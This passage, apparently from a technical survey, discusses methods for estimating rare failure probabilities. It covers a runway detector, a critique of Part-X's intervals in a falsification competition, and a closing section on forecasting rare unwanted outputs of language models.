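The runway detector had two inputs, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. Moss and colleagues assumed that the angle follows a normal distribution around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. At the same distance, a failure at 5 degrees therefore counts only about 1/3,000 as much as one at 3 degrees. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Plain Monte Carlo sampling would find only about 6 failures in 999 tests on average, so its estimate would typically be off by about 40 per cent.

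Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so Moss and colleagues checked the method's accuracy on artificial problems with known answers. On one problem, its estimate was off by less than 1 per cent after 999 tests, while Monte Carlo sampling had not produced a usable estimate after 252,500. On another, which had three separate failure regions, fitting the same model to tests at evenly spread Sobol points worked about as well as the method did.

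Each of the three kinds of test was also tried alone, on a problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 tests. Testing only near predicted edges gave an error of 94 per cent, because the search can concentrate on one region and miss the other. Testing only where the model was uncertain gave an error of 4.4 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for all three together. Most of the accuracy on this problem therefore came from these uncertainty tests, although the full method found far more failures.

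The final step weights the model's predictions rather than real test results, so if the model has missed a failure region, the estimate leaves it out too, and no weighting can correct this. The grid is also impractical for more than a few inputs. For systems whose results vary at random, Moss and colleagues instead weight the real test results, and they expect this method to work better with many inputs.

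Any such estimate also depends on the conditions assumed for real use. Suppose the runway detector failed whenever the angle exceeded 5 degrees, and the angle was normally distributed around 3 degrees. The failure probability would be about 0.003 per cent if the standard deviation were 0.5 degrees, but about 2.3 per cent, some 700 times as high, if it were 1 degree. Moss and colleagues suggest learning the distributions of such conditions from flight data.

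### Part-X and its intervals

Part-X estimates what share of the input space violates the specification. If all inputs are equally likely, this share is the failure probability. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe a method that works in boxes, much like ε-ProVe, but predicts the robustness between the samples:

1. Take a box of inputs, at first the whole input space. Simulate some inputs from it and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness.
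2. Simulate more inputs where the model suggests that the robustness may be lowest, and update the model.
3. If the model predicts with high confidence that the robustness is positive everywhere in the box, label the box as satisfying. If it predicts that the robustness is negative everywhere, label the box as violating.
4. If neither is true, cut the box in two and repeat the process for each part, until the simulation budget runs out or the boxes are too small to cut.

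Part-X also keeps testing the labelled boxes and can withdraw a label. The estimate is the fraction of the input space's volume that the violating boxes occupy.

Khandait and colleagues list 95 per cent intervals for this share. The table compares some of them with other results from the competition.

| Specification | Signals | Part-X interval | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed (AT2) | Free-form | 9.5% to 18% | Random sampling needed 7.6 simulations on average |
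| Engine speed (AT2) | Fixed format | 11.6% to 27.7% | Random sampling needed 18.8 |
| Second-gear rule | Fixed format | 0% to 0% | Random sampling needed 74.1, and Part-X found a violation in all ten runs |
| Five cars: gap holds at 8 (CC4) | Both | 0% to 0% | ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of ten runs |
| Five cars: every gap stays above 7.5 | Fixed format | 0% to 0% | Part-X found a violation in all ten runs |

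The first interval fits well. If between 9.5 and 18 per cent of inputs violate the rule, random sampling should need between 5.6 and 10.6 simulations on average to find a violation. In the fixed format, the same calculation gives 3.6 to 8.6, but random sampling needed 18.8 on average. If the interval were correct, the chance of an average that high over ten runs would be less than 1 per cent.

The intervals of zero are wrong. For CC4, Part-X also reported zero in the fixed format, where ForeSee searched the same kind of signal, so the form of the signals cannot explain the result. For the second-gear rule, Part-X reported zero even though its own simulations included violations. These violations are not extremely rare, since about one random input in 74 causes one.

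How Part-X counts violations probably explains the zeros. A box that contains both safe and violating inputs adds nothing to the estimate, however many violations the search has found there. In the throttle controller, where 1/240 of the inputs violate the limit, Part-X would have to halve the input space at least nine times before any box could lie entirely inside the violating triangle. Until then, it would report zero even if its model were perfect. After nine cuts, the first such box would cover 1/512 of the input space, less than half of the true 1/240.

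More inputs make this worse. In the competition, Part-X could use 2,000 simulations to calculate its intervals and needed at least 20 in each box to fit a model, so it could create at most about 100 boxes. If the boxes are similar in size, each results from six or seven cuts. The five-car benchmark has 40 inputs in the fixed format, so a typical box would still span the full range of at least 33 of them. Such a box is very unlikely to contain only violations.

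Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on how much volume Part-X mislabels, but they don't cover violations in boxes that Part-X never labels. The proof also assumes that the settings of the Gaussian process are known in advance and that the first samples produce a model that passes a standard check. If the model is too smooth, for instance, Part-X can label a box as satisfying even though it contains a narrow violating region.

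The "95 per cent" therefore means something different from the 95 per cent in a limit from independent random samples, which needs no model of the robustness. For the second-gear rule, 2,000 random simulations should include about 27 violations on average. A tester using Part-X should compare its interval with a random sample, and should reject an upper limit of zero if any search has found a violation. The volume of the undecided boxes would also be useful, because all the remaining violations could lie there.

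### Rare outputs of language models

Language models present the same problem, because a model that answers billions of requests may produce outputs that never appeared in a test of a few thousand. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compares two kinds of method for estimating the chance that a small language model produces a particular rare output when its inputs follow a known distribution. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the output, while the other methods extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises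 predictably as the number of requests grows, so the paper extends the trend to forecast what will happen with up to about a thousand times as many requests. This assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, so the forecast can fail if people start to use the model differently.
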